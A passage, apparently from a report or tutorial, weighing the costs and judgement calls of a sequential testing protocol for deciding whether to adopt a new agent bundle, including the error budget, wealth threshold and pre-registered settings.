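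The protocol also takes staff time, because someone has to establish the right answers for 100 stored requests, judge live outcomes without knowing which version produced them, and maintain two scaffolds for up to nine weeks. A shop that gets five requests a week would probably do better to repair visible faults and limit how much the agent can spend.

Several settings are matters of judgement, including the error budget. Halving it would have raised the wealth threshold to 40, and the bundle would have needed two more straight wins. Doubling it would have lowered the threshold to 10, and the developer would have adopted the bundle in week 9. The one-in-three chance of a payment flaw and the model's six-month life were also guesses. Writing these settings down before the results arrive stops the developer from changing them to suit the outcome, though they may still be wrong.
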